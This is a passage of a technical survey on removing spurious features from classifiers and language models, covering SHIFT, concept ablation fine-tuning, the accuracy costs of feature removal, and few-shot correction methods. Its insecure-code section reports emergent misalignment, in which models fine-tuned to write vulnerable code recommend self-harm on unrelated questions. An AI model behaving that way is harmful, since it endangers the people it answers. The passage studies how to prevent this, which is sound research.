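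"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The paper trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and then applied SHIFT.

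1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's loss m. Setting a feature's activation a to zero changes the loss by about −a × ∂m/∂a, so a single backward pass gives estimates for all the features. For early layers, where this is inaccurate, average the gradient over several values between a and zero.
2. Keep the features with large effects. There were 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
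3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46.
4. Set the rejected features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the output layer on the original biographies with those features still removed.

The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set.

| Classifier | Pythia, average | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, average | Gemma, worst group |
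|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

Before SHIFT, the predictions matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time for Pythia and 81.9% for Gemma. Afterward, they matched it about half of the time, as they should on balanced data.

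The retraining worked even though it used the same biographies from which the classifier had learned to use gender. Ordinary last-layer retraining would need biographies of female professors and male nurses. In this case, ablation had already removed most of the gender information, so the new output layer had to rely on profession.

Removing neurons instead of features worked much worse. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so Marks and colleagues chose which ones to remove automatically, using the balanced labels that SHIFT doesn't need. Removing the neurons most involved in gender still made the model worse at classifying professions, because many of them also helped with that task.

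Many random SAE features are probably inactive on these biographies, which weakens the random control. The researchers who judged the features had also built the dataset and knew that gender was the cue. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a person would recognise an unexpected cue.

A more serious objection is that the task needs only word-level features. Pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" reveal gender, while other words reveal the profession. Removing only the ten gender features at Pythia's input, before the model has combined any words, gives 85.6% average accuracy, compared with 88.5% from removing all 55. Deleting gendered words from the training biographies also works, and it doesn't require an SAE. A linear classifier trained this way on an early Pythia layer reaches 93.7% average accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group. SHIFT may still be useful for cues that no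 list of words can capture, but this experiment can't show that.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

SHIFT corrects a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which tries to stop a language model from learning the shortcut during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task.

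1. Find directions that may represent unwanted concepts, using PCA or an SAE.
2. Have a person examine texts with extreme scores and choose the directions to remove.
3. Fine-tune the model with those directions projected out of its activations.
4. Stop projecting and use the finished model normally.

The PCA version first fine-tunes a copy of the model in the ordinary way. For each input x, it computes

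d(x) = h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning,

and runs PCA on these differences. Anything that the original model encoded and fine-tuning left alone cancels out. The inputs can be the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to general chat prompts, so the method needs no examples of the situation in which the model will fail.

Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning can also miss a shortcut. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, centring the differences removes it, so the average difference is worth examining separately. And if an image network already distinguishes land from water, fine-tuning might create the shortcut just by changing the output weights. The penultimate-layer activations would then stay the same, so comparing them would not reveal the shortcut.

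The projection can have a lasting effect, as a simple case shows. Suppose a layer with weight matrix W takes the projected activations h′ as input. The gradient for W is the outer product δh′ᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output. Since h′ has no component along v, plain gradient descent never changes Wv, the layer's response to v. The error signal that reaches earlier layers through the projection also has no component along v, so it doesn't directly train them to produce more of the concept. When the projection ends, the layer responds to v as it did before fine-tuning. With optimisers that scale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, this holds only approximately.

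#### Pronouns and double questions

In two of the three test tasks, the cue accompanied the correct answer in every training example. In the pronoun task, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but gender also correlated with profession in the training examples. In the double-question task, the model was given two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sport and sentiment, each with its own answers, and had to learn which question to answer.

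The researchers then inverted the correlation in the test data. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning failed this test on the pronoun task and on most pairs of topics. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. On these tasks, CAFT worked better with SAEs than with PCA. The SAE features included ones for gender, profession and the topics of individual questions.

CAFT did not work for every pair of questions. It failed, for example, on a pair that combined a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns, because the researchers found it hard to isolate features for such closely related grammatical ideas.

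#### Insecure code

The third task concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to behave badly elsewhere. For example, models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws may recommend self-harm when asked unrelated questions. The goal was to teach a model to write insecure code without this side effect.

Here PCA worked better than the SAE, reducing the rate of misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B. Some of the removed directions were active on texts about crime, violence or secrets. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* gives a 10-fold reduction, with no loss of performance on the training task.

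The results may differ between tasks because training on insecure code changes the model in a few broad ways, which PCA on differences is well suited to find. The topic of a question is more specific, and an SAE trained on general text may already have a unit for it. The experiments don't test this explanation.

The controls show that CAFT did more than make the model learn less. Models trained on fewer examples of insecure code were much more misaligned than CAFT models at the same level of code vulnerability. Human judgement also contributed to the result, since removing the directions that people chose reduced misalignment more than removing random or top-ranked ones.

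#### Where CAFT can fail

Interpreting the directions takes a lot of manual work, and kh4dien and colleagues found that automated interpretation was not yet as good. The model can also still use a concept after the projection if the chosen directions capture only part of it. Even if the projection removes the concept completely, the model might learn a different shortcut that nobody anticipated. For emergent misalignment, the researchers expect that adding examples of good behaviour to the training data would work better than CAFT, which they propose for cases where such examples are unavailable.

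Removing a concept completely may also discard knowledge that the model needs. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes changing the weight gradients instead of the activations, to stop the model from learning the spurious correlation while leaving the concept available for legitimate uses. The method finds the direction without labels, from the weight changes made by LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small correction to its weights.

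### What removal can cost

Removing a spurious feature cleanly can still lower accuracy. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights fit the data in such models, and training tends to find the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

In the simplest example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest solution is 2z₁, which leaves out z₂ because z₂ never varied in training. With s, the smallest solution is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is 2, this matches the target, so the spurious feature improves predictions on inputs where z₂ isn't zero, even though it adds no information beyond z₁ and z₂.

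A third core feature shows how removal can help one group and harm another. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, again with a single training example in which only z₁ is non-zero. The model with s now predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Removing s raises the error from 0 to 2 on an example where only z₂ is 1, and lowers it from 4 to 2 where only z₃ is 1. (The paper's text reverses the two groups, but its table of weights agrees with this calculation.)

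Khani and Liang found the same pattern in an experiment with 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs. The network had to predict whether a person wore lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of people | With the earrings feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
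| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by only one point, but the changes for individual groups ranged from −11 to +26 points. Worst-group accuracy rose a great deal, while accuracy fell most for people who wore both, so whether this is an improvement depends on the goal.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. In a linear example with two spurious features, deleting one raised the other's weight from 2/3 to 1. On CelebA, deleting hair colour lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people who wore only earrings. Someone who removes a known spurious feature should therefore search again for unknown ones.

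These experiments removed the feature before training, so they are most relevant to methods that retrain the network. Removing the feature also does less harm when there is more training data. In a test with pairs of digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature narrowed as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can help as well. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the feature on those labels. This second model had an average accuracy of 83.2% and kept most of the gain for people who wore only earrings.

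### When the stable feature is hard to find

All of these methods need someone to identify the unwanted feature. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods instead look for the stable features by comparing environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding them this way can take too much computation even when the data contain enough information.

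In Zhou and colleagues' construction, the label depends on one hidden combination of a few input features. An additional input equals the label times a number that differs between environments, plus noise, so its correlation with the label is unstable. An exhaustive search can find the hidden combination from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Any fast algorithm that found the combination would also solve another search problem that they assume is hard. This assumption is plausible, but they don't derive it from a more established one.

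The difficulty lies in finding the core feature. The spurious feature is a single known coordinate whose correlation with the label visibly changes, so a researcher could delete it, but the remaining prediction problem would still be hard and would contain no shortcut. The theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt that ablation can work once someone has found the spurious feature.

Zhou and colleagues' results on the variety of environments are more relevant in practice. For a model with normally distributed features in which the label causes the spurious ones, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

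k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of core directions, E the number of environments and γ how much the spurious correlations differ between them. Halving γ quadruples the data required. If the environments don't differ at all, no amount of data is enough, which matches Choe and colleagues' point about equal colour flips in Colored MNIST.

In synthetic tests, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. But the problem becomes tractable when simple statistics, such as each feature's correlation with the label, vary between environments for spurious features but not for core ones. Zhou and colleagues think Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA roughly meet this condition. Success on those datasets may therefore not carry over to subtler cues.

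### Correcting a network with eight counterexamples

Most published corrections used hundreds of images in which cue and label conflict, at least for tuning. Delzer and Bender compared five methods using far fewer such images. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on nine datasets. Eight of these had 800 training and 200 validation images, including only eight training and two validation images from each rare group. The cues included background brightness, the opacity of a watermark, gender, and the colour cast of tissue images from different hospitals. The ninth was a medical dataset in which the size of ovarian follicles naturally correlates with their stage of growth.

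P-ClArC projects out the cue direction v and then fine-tunes the later layers. RR-ClArC leaves the activations unchanged but penalises the squared sensitivity of the output to movement along v. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

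The table averages Delzer and Bender's results over the nine datasets. All methods except CFKD used the true group labels.

| Method | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

P-ClArC, the method closest to plain ablation, improved the average over groups on every dataset, and fine-tuning usually took only a minute or two. But it was no better overall than Group DRO for the worst group.

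The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This network stood in for a human expert, and the other methods had no such help. CFKD failed on one version of the tissue dataset, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and the researchers could not find out why.

Last-layer retraining did poorly in Delzer and Bender's comparison, but it had an unusual disadvantage. To give every method the same data, they retrained on images the network had already seen, usually just 32 of them. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 correctly, leaving almost no error to learn from. The result therefore doesn't contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, who recommend new images for this step.

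Almost every method had trouble because each rare group had only two validation images. A group's measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor setting could score best by luck. This mattered most for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings to tune, including the layer at which to act. For the background-brightness cue, projecting after the first convolutional layer worked best. For gender, the best layer differed between two versions of the same dataset, and in one of them, tuning on the validation images selected the wrong layer.

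Delzer and Bender also tried replacing true group labels with labels made by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and a person had to draw most of the clusters by hand. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average accuracy on one watermark dataset fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. On one tissue dataset, the clusters followed a black bar in a few images instead of the hospital's colour cast. The bar had not been planted and appeared in only one class by chance.
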